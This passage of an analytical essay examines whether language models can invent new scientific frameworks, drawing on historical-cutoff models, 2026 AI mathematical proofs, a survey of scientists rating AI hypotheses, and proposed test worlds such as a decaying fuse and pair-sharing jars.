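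The cut-off date also determines what a success would mean. Zahavy claims that no language model could have reached the equivalence principle. Einstein published his first version of it in 1907, so the training data of a model with a 1911 cut-off could include it. The model would still have to discover that gravity is the curvature of space and time and find the right equations, which would be an extraordinary achievement. But Zahavy could reply that it had started with the crucial axiom. A cut-off at the end of 1906 would test his claim more directly.

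Five researchers have proposed a procedure called the Einstein Test. Developers first submit their system's design and training method. A committee of experts then chooses a historical breakthrough and assembles the knowledge available before it, and the system may use nothing else. The testers describe the unsolved problems of the period. If the system asks for an experiment that was possible at the time, a second team supplies the data. The system passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical discovery or better.

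Allowing experiments makes this a fairer test than asking a model to work everything out from books. The hard part is describing the problem without giving away the solution. The proposal warns against an inadvertent "guiding hand", but its example for special relativity includes asking the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. Nobody had observed this effect before 1905, and it is one of the theory's most surprising predictions, so a system told about it would already have much of the answer.

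The proposal does not specify how much time a system should get or how many breakthroughs it must reproduce. The number of attempts also matters, because if a model writes a thousand theories and a historian picks the one that resembles Einstein's, the historian has done the evaluation, which is the part of discovery that Sutton says generative models lack. A fair test would require the system to choose its own final answer.

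### A model from before 1900

Michael Hla, an independent AI researcher, has tried something close to Hassabis's test. He trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on texts from before 1900 and then gave it observations that had led physicists to quantum theory and relativity. One was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Hla reports that the model failed in most cases. It wrote plausible physics in the style of the period but apparently did not understand how the phenomena were related.

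The model's best answer was that light breaks up into a large number of separate pulses. This sounds like Einstein's 1905 proposal that light comes in quanta, or packets of energy, but it also sounds like physics from before 1900. In 1897 George Stokes had explained the newly discovered X-rays as a succession of independent pulses in the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. Newton had proposed much earlier that light consists of particles. The model may have been recalling one of these ideas, so even with a strict cut-off, a promising phrase does not prove that the model constructed anything.

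Einstein's proposal went further because it gave the energy of each packet as *hf*, where *f* is the frequency of the light and *h* is a constant Max Planck introduced in 1900. If an electron needs energy *W* to escape from the metal, it can leave with at most *hf* − *W*. Brighter light of the same colour should therefore release more electrons but not faster ones, while light of a higher frequency should release faster ones. The reported answer about pulses includes no such relation, so it cannot predict new cases, which frame construction requires it to do.

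For general relativity, Hla also gave the model Einstein's elevator thought experiment. The model only had to recognise what followed from it, without having to imagine the situation in which, on Zahavy's account, Einstein made his leap. If a model can draw little from the thought experiment even when given it, the cause may be poor reasoning in general, and we can infer little from its failure about whether language models lack a special faculty for such leaps.

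### Talkie-1930

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger historical model, Talkie-1930, which came out in April 2026. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text written before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. Its developers chose that cutoff because American copyright on works from 1930 had expired. Talkie was the largest historical model they knew of. Others include Ranke-4B and Mr. Chatterbox.

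Talkie's training data runs up to 1930 and includes relativity, so the model cannot be used for Hassabis's test. Its makers suggest testing it on later ideas, such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, though their published results are more modest.

One experiment measured the model's surprise at nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. Surprise is measured in bits per byte of text, and is higher when the model assigns the text a lower probability. It rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This suggests that the cut-off mostly worked, but it is little evidence of foresight, because unfamiliar names and words alone may make a description of a later event surprising.

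In a second experiment, Levine and colleagues tested whether Talkie, a model that had never read about digital computers, could learn to program. They showed it a few examples of Python code and gave it 100 attempts at each problem in a standard test. It did far worse than a model trained on the modern web, although historical models improved slowly with size. All its correct solutions were either simple one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In one problem, the prompt contained a function that encoded a message by moving every letter five places forward in the alphabet. Talkie wrote the decoder by copying the function and changing a plus sign to a minus.

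The researchers think this suggests that the model understands inverse functions. It may, but with 100 attempts the model could also have copied the example and changed the right character by luck. Even if it did understand, the examples had supplied the programming language and its basic operations. The task tests how well a model can work in a new framework, not whether it can construct one, as rediscovering Turing's 1936 results would require.

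### Leaks from the future

Some information from after 1930 got past Talkie-1930's cut-off. When asked about the American president in 1936, an earlier version with 7 billion parameters named Franklin Roosevelt and listed New Deal laws. The larger version knows some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. 张 adds that it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s.

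Later knowledge can get into the training data through a document with the wrong date, or through a modern introduction or footnote in an old book. Levine and colleagues used a program to find and remove documents with anachronistic phrases, but it missed some. Modern software that transcribes scanned pages also sometimes inserts modern facts.

The second stage of training can also introduce modern influences. To teach Talkie to hold a conversation, its makers began with etiquette manuals, cookbooks and other old reference works. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge its answers and trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. After this process, the smaller version wrote in the style of internet lists. A judge trained on modern physics might similarly reward answers that sound modern, even if the judge's own output never includes a modern theory.

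These leaks cast more doubt on successes than on failures. If a historical model produced general relativity, its makers would have to search the whole training set for a stray footnote or a misdated textbook before anyone could treat the result as a discovery. A few leaks would not explain a failure to produce the theory.

### Too little text or a missing ability

The main problem with historical models is that they are weak. Training Talkie took about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations, by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token, which is roughly a fifteenth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues planned to match GPT-3 next. They estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. For comparison, Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion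 tokens in 2024.

The text's quality is a problem as well as its quantity. Every page from 1930 has to be scanned, and conventional software makes many mistakes when transcribing it. For the same amount of computation, models trained on these transcriptions learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70 per cent.

To see how much the old text mattered, Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" on web text, with the same architecture and amount of computation. Talkie did worse on average, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models were similar in basic language understanding and arithmetic, so the old text doesn't seem to have hurt Talkie's basic abilities much. But neither model is nearly strong enough for the tasks that matter here. In *NewtonBench*,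 even DeepSeek-V3, a far stronger model, did badly compared with R1, which DeepSeek had trained to reason at length. Talkie's second stage of training taught it to follow instructions and converse, not to work through hard problems.

The modern twin could also help to interpret a failure. Its training data probably includes many explanations of relativity. If it still can't work out a simple consequence of the equivalence principle, such as the bending of light, then the same failure in a historical model is no evidence that the historical model lacks a special ability to construct frames.

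A critic could object that Einstein read far less than Talkie did. Someone who read 300 words a minute for eight hours a day would read about a billion words in twenty years, while Talkie's 260 billion tokens are roughly 200 billion words. On this view, old text is scarce only for a learner that needs an enormous amount of it. This is a serious criticism of how language models learn, and their architecture may well be part of the cause. But it differs from the claim of an architectural gap, which is that frame default would remain however much text and computation a model had, and results from a weak model trained on scarce data cannot test that claim.

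For now, researchers have to choose between historical models that were not trained on the answer but are too weak to find it and modern models that are strong enough but were trained on it. Unsolved problems avoid this difficulty. Sendhil Mullainathan, a co-author of the orbit study, thinks current models cannot yet infer general laws from sparse data. Yet 张 reports that Mullainathan called an AI's May 2026 disproof of an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős a real conceptual advance. He said the AI had introduced some small new abstractions while solving the problem, although it had also drawn on ideas already in the mathematical literature.

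## Results and ideas from systems in use

For the previously unsolved problems that AI systems settled in 2026, contamination matters less than how much of the framework people had already supplied. If people posed the problem, defined its concepts and set the test for success, a system that finds the missing proof has worked within their framework, however hard the proof was.

### Answers to other people's questions

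On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a large batch of mathematical results from an unreleased model. *The Mathocalypse* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, counts 372 major results. Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026) counts 722 manuscripts; one result can fill several. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and corrected 14 because of sign errors. Some results come with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

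*OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) catalogues the results in theoretical computer science and neighbouring subjects, many of which answer well-known questions. One shows that five colours are not enough to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. Mathematicians have wondered since 1950 how many colours this takes. The computer scientist Henry Yuen (2026) writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that an earlier batch included a problem he had spent a couple of years on as a graduate student.

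The table gives four of the October results that Aaronson discusses, with what researchers had expected.

| Question | Open since | Answer compared with expectations |
|---|---|---|
| Can a certain kind of very shallow quantum circuit tell odd from even? | 1999 | No; researchers had been closing in on a proof |
| How many fewer queries can a quantum computer need than a randomised one? | 1998 | Nearly the largest gap that earlier results allowed |
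| Is the Unique Games Conjecture true? | 2002 | Yes, though many experts had doubted it |
| Can a quantum computer perform any operation quickly if it can consult a suitable classical table? | 2007 | Yes; most experts expected no |

The last row is evidence against the simplest form of frame default, because a model that relied on prevailing opinion would have tried to prove the opposite. But a proof checker treats popular and unpopular answers alike, so training on checked proofs gives a model little incentive to favor the majority view. Because the list contains only successes, it shows what the model can do but not how often it fails.

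In all four cases, people had supplied the question, its concepts and the standard of proof. The model may still have had to invent something to reach the answer, and the Unique Games Conjecture is the clearest example.

### The Unique Games Conjecture

The conjecture is about puzzles made of many small constraints. For example, each variable might take a value from 0 to 6, and each constraint might fix the difference between two variables on a seven-hour clock, such as *x* − *y* = 3 or *y* − *z* = 5. Such constraints are called unique because the value of *x* determines the value of *y*. If a solution satisfies every constraint, it is easy to find. You can guess a value for *x*, work out the variables that share a constraint with it, and continue from those, starting again with another of the seven values if you reach a contradiction.

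This method fails if even a few constraints are wrong, because each wrong one passes its error on to everything after it. In 2002 Subhash Khot, then a doctoral student, conjectured that no efficient method can replace it. He proposed that it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which some solution satisfies 99 per cent of the constraints from puzzles in which no solution satisfies more than 1 per cent. This means that a fast way to tell them apart would also give a fast way to solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows one. His conjecture covers any percentages below 100 and above zero, provided the variables have enough possible values. With seven values, random guessing satisfies about one constraint in seven, so the 1 per cent case needs at least a hundred values.

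Many practical problems depend on the answer. One is Max Cut, where the task is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Since the 1990s, computer scientists have had a fast method that always gets at least 87.8 per cent of the maximum. If the conjecture is true, guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard, and the same goes for a family of such problems.

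Researchers prove that a puzzle is hard by translating a problem they already know to be hard into it. They usually do this with an error-correcting code, which represents each value as a long string of bits, so that a test reading very few bits can catch most invalid strings. The "long code" for three values uses the eight three-bit strings, listed in order from 000 to 111. It encodes the second value as the second bit of each string, which gives 00110011.

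A noise test then picks one of the listed strings at random, flips each of its bits with a small probability, and checks whether the code has the same entry for the original and the altered string. At a 1 per cent flip probability, the code 00110011 passes 99 per cent of the time, because only a flip of the second bit matters. When there are a great many values, a code that records the majority vote of each string's bits passes only about 94 per cent of the time. The test can therefore distinguish a code for one value from a code that blends many.

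The long code uses 256 bits to encode a choice among eight values, while the Hadamard code, another standard code, uses only 8. Earlier attempts on the conjecture relied on these two codes and got stuck, but OpenAI's model used neither. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years and is married to Aaronson, wrote to him that the model "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", built by "some crazy recursive construction". In *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (2026), Aaronson describes the code as based on a tree and credits the AI with discovering it.

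Moshkovitz was much less impressed by the writing. She complained that the manuscript was impossible to read without AI help, cited earlier work without explaining how it got around known impossibility results, and left its main claims so scattered that she had to ask GPT-6 Astra to assemble them. Aaronson says in *Podcast about the Topic* that she then studied the proof with Khot, Johan Håstad, Dor Minzer and others, and was lecturing on it by November. Her recorded talk lasts three hours and stops before the soundness analysis, the part of the proof that deals with puzzles no solution can come close to satisfying.

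### A new object in old terms

The code is hard to reconcile with the view that models only recombine what they have read, and the proof is a counterexample if "recombination" means rearranging known constructions. Evans-Greenwood's comparison with a train that cannot lay track also fits poorly, because specialists had worked on this problem for two decades without finding such a code. A critic could answer that trees, recursion and noise tests are all old ideas, but the ingredients of negative numbers and general relativity were old too.

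People have since reused other AI ideas too. Aaronson (2026), *Archive for May, 2026*, reports that mathematicians, including Will Sawin, built a counterexample to another conjecture. They did almost all the work themselves, but took their inspiration directly from a GPT model's refutation of Erdős's old unit distance conjecture. The model's idea seems to have solved a second problem with human help, which would make it more than a lucky trick.

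The Unique Games proof can also be read as adding an object to the field without changing the field's concepts. Everyone working on the conjecture knew that a proof would probably need a code with a suitable test, and the model found one, much as Le Verrier found Neptune. The definitions of a unique game and of NP-hardness did not change, so the proof is an impressive case of what Boden calls exploration.

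What human specialists did in the same months supports this reading. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) tells how Minzer, at MIT, heard on 11 September that OpenAI might have a proof. He and two doctoral students had recently proved a weaker statement, the 4-to-1 Games Conjecture, in which each value at one end of a constraint can go with up to four values at the other. They posted an unpolished 95-page manuscript three days later. As Huxiu explains, their proof also used a new error-correcting code. Devising codes is what researchers in this field do when the existing ones fail, so the AI's code was new in the way that good work in the field is new. (OpenAI's manuscript carries a later date, 23 September, but the rumours of its proof began before Minzer's group had posted anything.)

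Khot's own contribution looks more like building a new framework than the proof does. Before 2002, researchers asked how well they could approximate individual problems. His conjecture gave a single reason why so many problems become hard to approximate beyond a particular point, and predicted where that point would be for problems nobody had yet analysed. The mathematician Avi Wigderson says in the Simons Foundation's *Approximately Hard*, "It creates a theory." The lists by Aaronson and Fortnow contain no AI conjecture that has done anything similar.

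That absence is weak evidence, though. The importance of Khot's conjecture took years to become clear, and OpenAI's release is a few weeks old. A list of solved problems is also the wrong place to look for new questions. When the release came out, almost nobody had understood any of the proofs, so one of the manuscripts could easily contain a useful new definition that nobody has noticed.

### Elliptic curves of record rank

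In the other well-known case of the autumn, people supplied the method as well as the question. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation of the form *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*. Mathematicians look for its rational points, where *x* and *y* are both whole numbers or fractions. For example, *y*² = *x*³ + 17 has the rational points (−2, 3) and (2, 5). A straight line through two rational points generally meets the curve at a third, which is also rational. The line through these two points meets the curve again at (1/4, 33/8). Drawing more lines and reflecting points in the horizontal axis gives infinitely many rational points.

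The rank is the number of independent starting points this process needs to reach all the infinitely many rational points. A curve with only finitely many rational points has rank 0. The example has rank 2, since every rational point on it comes from the two above. Most curves have rank 0 or 1, and high ranks are extremely rare. Noam Elkies of Harvard found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and he and Zev Klagsbrun reached 29 in 2024.

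In August 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the systems engineer Ava Howell announced curves of rank at least 30 and then 31. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* that Claude beat the record in days. Three curves of rank at least 32 followed. Elkies, Klagsbrun and Samuel Li, a chip engineer and amateur number theorist, found two, and a group at the University of Sydney found the third. Li estimates that he and others have searched about 10¹⁹ curves.

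There are too many curves to search blindly. All the new records rely on a technique that Elkies introduced in 2006, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. He found a surface that yields high-rank curves when sliced in the right way, so the search can focus on promising candidates. Andrej Dujella, who keeps the list of records, calls AI "a real participant in the search" but notes that a human constructed the underlying geometric object two decades ago.

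The test of success was just as explicit. In June, David Renshaw of Carnegie Mellon University set up the Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard, a public ranking of certified curves. Its *curve #302* is Howell's entry for rank 31, with 31 independent points that anybody can check. A system can make progress here by trying again, and it gets credit for a new idea only if the idea produces a better curve.

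Some of the work was new, though. For years Elkies's surface was the only one useful for this purpose, but Li has found several others since August. Quanta Magazine credits him with finding them, and it is unclear how much his AI tools contributed.

The record is little evidence of whether a model could have had a deeper idea, because the search did not need one. A harder question is whether ranks have an upper limit. Blair Butler, of the Sydney group, thinks answering it would take "some kind of genuine new idea". His colleague Lewis Combes had half expected new records every week after August, which would have suggested that somebody had an unpublished method for producing arbitrarily high ranks. Those records did not come, and he sees no hint that any person or machine has such a method. If nobody has found one, the failure to find it is not evidence of anything specific to language models.

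### A repeat pattern near a known enzyme

Collins would not be surprised by this, since he counts mathematics as a closed domain, with agreed objects and rules. Biology is often less settled. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had set up a molecular biology laboratory and made a first discovery there. Claude agents read the literature and form hypotheses, and human scientists test them. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026) describes what the agents found and why biologists objected.

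A system of 950 agents searched a library of DNA sequences for 21 hours and found a pattern of repeats around an enzyme that biologists already knew. Anthropic believes nobody had described the pattern before. The announcement called it reminiscent of the pattern that led to CRISPR, the gene-editing technique.

One biologist replied, in a widely shared post that Eli Lilly's chief executive agreed with, that finding clusters of strange genes and repeats is often the easy part. The history of CRISPR supports this. Japanese researchers noticed odd repeats in the DNA of a gut bacterium in 1987 but did not know their function. In 2005, several groups reported that the stretches between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses, and suggested that bacteria keep a record of past infections to defend themselves. Experiments confirmed this in 2007, and researchers turned the system into a gene-editing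 tool in 2012. Noticing the repeats took care, but the idea that bacteria inherit a memory of infections changed what biologists thought bacteria could do.

Anthropic's agents have reported something like the 1987 observation of the repeats later named CRISPR. Because of CRISPR, repeats beside an enzyme are now a well-known sign that something interesting may be going on, so the agents probably used a familiar frame to decide where to look. That frame was the right one if the repeats turn out to work like CRISPR, but if they do something else, somebody still has to work out what it is.

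Critics dispute the agents' credit for the discovery on two grounds. They point to earlier research, and if it had already described the pattern, the agents discovered nothing new. They also object to AI companies presenting their systems as discoverers rather than as instruments like the microscope, because they say scientific knowledge comes from many people working together with a growing set of tools. The question of frames depends less on who gets the credit than on which steps the agents carried out. They narrowed a huge library down to one candidate worth testing, which is valuable work but not an explanation.

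### Scientists rate hypotheses about their own puzzles

Single discoveries are a poor guide to how models usually behave, because companies announce the best ones. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a far larger sample. An earlier version had a harsher title, *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*.

The researchers collected 121,640 preprints posted after 2023, about two thirds of them in biology and most of the rest in medicine, with some social science and chemistry. A model extracted each preprint's puzzle, background facts and hypotheses. The researchers discarded any puzzle whose wording was too close to the preprint's answer. They then gave each remaining puzzle and its background to 26 language models and asked for as many hypotheses as the preprint contained. Seven models were trained to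 reason at length before answering, and the other 19 were ordinary chat models.

Bao and colleagues invited the preprints' authors to judge the results. Each author saw five AI hypotheses about the puzzle in their own paper, chosen to differ as much as possible. They rated each hypothesis from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and said how willing they would be to pursue it. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 gave usable answers, for a total of 25,139 sets of ratings.

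To measure variety, the researchers converted each hypothesis into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared the lists. The chat models' hypotheses clustered together, even when the models came from different companies. The reasoning models' hypotheses varied more, with no statistically significant difference in variety from the human authors' hypotheses. Like the comparison of DeepSeek's two models in *NewtonBench*, this result suggests that a narrow range of ideas is not a fixed property of language models.

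The models did much worse at proposing that something has no effect. Human authors proposed such a null hypothesis in only 0.8 per cent of papers, and every model did so far less often. In 90.6 per cent of the cases where the human authors proposed one, none of the models did. Neither web search nor access to the paper's introduction closed the gap.

Bao and colleagues suspect that models propose few nulls because scientists seldom publish null results, so few appear in the training data. They also considered whether training on human preferences makes models too agreeable, but models without that training did not consistently propose more nulls. This is evidence, at least for this habit, against one explanation of frame default, that later training rewards conventional answers.

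This habit is striking, but it doesn't show that the models can't propose nulls, because nobody asked them to. Similarly, Shigemura's models never resorted to magic unprompted but did so readily on request. Bao and colleagues doubt that prompting would help, but the experiment they cite tested models acting as judges, which barely used the ends of the rating scale even when told to. That doesn't show what would happen if somebody asked a model to list effects that might turn out not to exist.

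The human authors also had the advantage of writing up finished studies, so some may have proposed a null because they already had reason to expect one. The researchers acknowledge that these authors could draw on preliminary results that the prompts did not include.

For the hypothesis about frames, the larger limitation is that the authors set the terms of the puzzle. "This protein slows tumour growth" and "this protein has no effect on tumour growth" refer to the same things and the same possible relation between them. Choosing between these statements, or producing a wide variety of similar ones, only involves choosing laws within a given frame. A model could have proposed that tumour growth was the wrong thing to measure, but neither the measure of variety nor the count of nulls would have identified that as a change of frame.

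The ratings have limits too. All the scientists knew that the ideas came from AI. Senior scientists were less willing than junior ones to pursue the ideas, even when they rated them no lower. Each model had one attempt and could not revise it, and the study covers general-purpose models that predate the autumn's proofs.

The scientists were more willing to pursue an idea if it resembled their own, and they gave its probability of being true more than twice as much weight as its novelty. If a model did suggest a new framework, it would look improbable to scientists working within the old one, and they might never pursue it. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) warns that AI could produce a flood of incremental results while changes of framework become rarer, because its makers optimise it to work within existing frameworks. Bao and colleagues' evidence suggests that the people choosing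 among AI's ideas would contribute to this.

*The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (2026) argues, by contrast, that scientific fields get locked into frameworks for historical reasons, and that AI might escape because it lacks human habits such as preferring ideas that can be pictured. It adds that AI could try forgotten formalisms on current problems and manipulate formal structures regardless of what they mean. Moshkovitz's remark that the new code was "alien craziness" fits this argument fairly well. But the survey casts doubt on the claim that AI does not inherit the causes of lock-in, because the models neglected nulls even more than the scientific literature does.

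Models did no better as critics. Bao and colleagues asked several to rate the same ideas, and no model's ratings correlated with the scientists' above 0.35. The models rated nearly every idea as fairly good, and they rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own (6.67 to 4.36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash). Sutton's complaint about missing evaluation applies here, but training can improve a model's judgment. After the researchers trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, on the scientists' preferences, it picked the more novel of two biology hypotheses 69 per cent of the time. For comparison, pairs of human reviewers agree 61 per cent of the time when they compare conference papers.

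### Research without an answer key

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tested models on its own daily work, including planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. Its staff grade the results by the standard they would apply to a colleague. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models of October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the criteria on average. Three weeks later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra also averaged 65 per cent, while Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. None of the six models in the November test reached the employee standard on any task.

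In the research tasks, Hong found that the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. These results are closer to the behavioural claim than any of the mathematical results, because the models had to choose which questions to pursue.

In October, GPT-6 Astra misread a surprising result in a pilot experiment it ran on other models. It had set the limit on answer length too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned nothing, and it reported these failures as a key finding about what the other models could do. A good researcher would have suspected the experimental setup first. Astra had the facts it needed and the correct explanation was ordinary, so the mistake was a failure of abduction rather than a failure to invent a framework.

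Most of Epoch's work doesn't call for new frameworks, so the test mainly measures judgement and taste. Some of the faults may also come from how the models are run. The models relied on their first attempts, much as Astra stopped well before its turns ran out in Yang and colleagues' simulated room. A harness that required a second attempt might change the result. Models have improved quickly on some tasks. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try.

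*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), a related experiment from Epoch, directly tests whether agents can produce an idea that is new to them. The agents had to improve the training of a language model as much as a recent human technique did, without having seen the paper that introduced it. In that technique, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents' best attempts achieved 15 per cent of the technique's gains, although the agents spent thousands of dollars on computing time.

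The agents were given the goal and the measure of success, as in the mathematics, but they still fell far short. This may be because OpenAI's proofs came from an unreleased model, and because a mathematical system can check a step with very little compute, whereas an agent needs a training run to test a training method. Owen and Bye describe their results as early, and the results rest on a single technique. They chose one that had worked, and many human teams with the same budget would presumably not have found it either.

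## How to design an experiment that tells the two apart

Epoch's agents may have missed the training technique because they couldn't have come up with it, or just because each test cost so much. Researchers can rarely separate such causes in real research, where nobody controls both what a model has read and how hard its problem is, but an experimenter can control both by inventing the problem.

### What the test needs

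The experimenter has to know the true structure of the test world, because otherwise nobody can tell a correct new framework from a plausible story. The structure must also be absent from the model's training data, which is easier to ensure with an invented world than with historical cases like those in the Einstein Test. Wiemann and colleagues kept 11 of their 22 worlds private, which should keep those 11 out of later models' training data.

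Altering a known law is a quick way to make such a world, but the result may stay close to what models already know. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, several AI agents propose changes to the structure of a published law, and a judge picks the winner partly for its physical plausibility. A model would probably think of a law that a judge finds plausible. Still, a model can fail in a world it designed. In work by Yang and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra designed three new scenes around a mistake it had corrected in an earlier one. When Astra then explored those scenes, it did not identify the altered laws in any of them.

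A familiar frame must also fit the early evidence. Otherwise the model will have little to give up, as in the unfamiliar games. The experimenter can check this by asking the model for predictions after it has seen that evidence. If the model doesn't give the familiar answer nearly every time, the test isn't measuring a default.

After that, the frames have to predict different results. A small example comes from one of Yang and colleagues' scenes, where a red ball and a blue ball changed colours when they collided, and changed back when they collided again. The balls might have been exchanging colours, or each might have been flipping between red and blue. Astra identified a collision between two red balls as the deciding test, because they would stay red if balls exchange colours and turn blue if each one flips. They stayed red, as the exchange explanation predicted.

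A test should score a language model's explanations as well as its predictions, because a flexible formula can fit the data while being wrong about what exists. When Wiemann and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 more rounds of experiments, its prediction error kept falling, but its explanations did not improve significantly after the fourth round.

The model also has to notice the misfit without being warned about it. Yang and colleagues gave no warning in their prompt, and they let the final report include only interpretations the model had already written in its notes. Otherwise, asking for a report might prompt the model to find something odd in hindsight.

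Even a reasoner that compares explanations correctly can fail to notice that all of them are bad. Suppose it starts with two familiar laws that it considers equally likely. The data have a probability of one in ten million under one law and one in a billion under the other. If it assumes one of the two must be true, it will give the better law a probability of 99 per cent, even though that law fits the data very badly. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns of this problem and recommends checking whether the favoured model could plausibly have produced the data, and keeping a record of anomalies. Such a check might have helped GPT-5.5 in Wiemann and colleagues' world with three kinds of particle, where four of its fits in a row levelled off at about the same large error and it still did not try another kind of law.

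Finally, the new frame has to transfer to fresh cases. A reasoner can patch a familiar frame to fit any finite set of observations, so only cases that weren't used in the patching can show that the frame is a patched one. Vafa and colleagues' inductive-bias probe relies on the same idea.

### A fuse that burns more and more slowly

Suppose the experimenter decides that a fuse 100 units long loses 1 per cent of its remaining length each second. Most people would expect a fuse to burn at a steady rate, which here would be 1 unit a second. After *t* seconds, the true length is 100 × 0.99ᵗ and the expected length is 100 − *t*.

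| Time | Loses 1 per cent a second | Loses 1 unit a second |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 95.1 | 95.0 |
| 20 seconds | 81.8 | 80.0 |
| 50 seconds | 60.5 | 50.0 |
| 100 seconds | 36.6 | 0 |

If the lengths given to the model are rounded to the nearest unit, the two laws produce identical readings for the first ten seconds, so steady burning is a sensible assumption at that stage. The experimenter then gives the model the more precise readings at 20 and 50 seconds, without comment, and asks it to predict the length of this fuse at 100 seconds and the length of a new fuse that starts at 300 units and burns for 10 seconds.

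| The model's account | This fuse at 100 seconds | New fuse after 10 seconds | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| It burns 1 unit a second, and the later readings are errors | 0 | 290.0 | Default |
| It burned 0.91 units a second until 20 seconds, and 0.71 since | 25.0 | 290.9 | Patching |
| Its length follows a quadratic curve through the readings | 41.1 | 290.5 | Patching |
| It loses 1 per cent a second | 36.6 | 271.3 | The new law |

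The prediction for 100 seconds doesn't separate the accounts very well. The quadratic curve misses by only 4.5 units, which a lenient marker might accept, even though the curve also implies that the fuse grows longer again after about two minutes. The new fuse is a better test. Both patches describe how the first fuse burned over time, so they subtract about 9 units from a fuse of any length. Only the percentage law gives a loss of nearly 29. Zhang makes the same distinction in Decay World and fails any account that subtracts a fixed amount.

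The experimenter can also swap the roles of the two laws. If the experimenter describes the same quantity as a radioactive sample, the familiar law is a fixed percentage loss, so the true law in this version would be a loss of 1 unit a second. A model that fails equally often in both versions is probably relying on whichever law is familiar. If it fails only when the true law is a percentage loss, it may find percentages harder. The swap would avoid the problem with *SciGame*, where altered laws may have been harder to guess than the originals.

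Another version could replace the fuse with a made-up word. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) similarly hides gene names from AI agents that analyse biological data, and also reverses the evidence to see whether their answers change. The agents responded more to the reversal when the names were hidden. The paper suggests that prior knowledge can override evidence that agents are able to analyse, which would be frame default rather than inability.

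### Jars that share what they contain

The fuse problem tests whether a model can abandon a default, but success wouldn't show that it can build a new framework. Both laws are standard textbook material, and both use the same two quantities, a length and a time. In Li and colleagues' notation, the model has to change T but not Σ.

A harder version uses three sealed, empty jars, each with a gauge. Each pair of jars has an amount assigned to it, and each gauge shows the total for the pairs that include its jar. At first nobody moves the jars, and every pair's amount shrinks by 1 per cent a second, so every reading falls at that rate too. These early readings perfectly fit the familiar account that each jar contains something that decays.

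Then somebody takes a jar out of the room. Suppose that jars A, B and C read 100, 50 and 70 just before this happens. If AB stands for the amount shared by A and B, then

AB + AC = 100, AB + BC = 50, AC + BC = 70.

Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third gives 2 × AB = 80, so AB is 40, AC is 60 and BC is 10. Removing jar C also removes AC and BC, so A and B both drop to 40. The natural account doesn't explain why removing one jar would affect the others.

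For the test, the experimenter presents three new jars, D, E and F, which read 90, 80 and 50, and asks what D and E will read when F is removed.

| The model's account | D | E | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each jar contains its own amount | 90 | 80 | Default |
| Removing a jar drains 60 from one neighbour and 10 from the other, as before | 30 | 70 | Patching |
| The amounts belong to pairs of jars | 60 | 60 | Construction |

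A model that has found the pairs can work out the answer from the three readings, without seeing anyone remove a jar from this group. It can also predict that a jar alone in a room will read zero. One removal may be too little evidence to suggest the idea of pairs, so the experimenter should show the model several and record how many it needs.

Physicists already assign gravitational potential energy to pairs of bodies, so a model might recall the idea of using pairs rather than invent it. Every structure a person can design will have some familiar parts, as general relativity did. But the experimenter can generate many worlds in which the amounts belong to different things, such as groups of three jars or the intervals between two events. If a model succeeds only where the idea has a well-known counterpart, recall is the more likely explanation.

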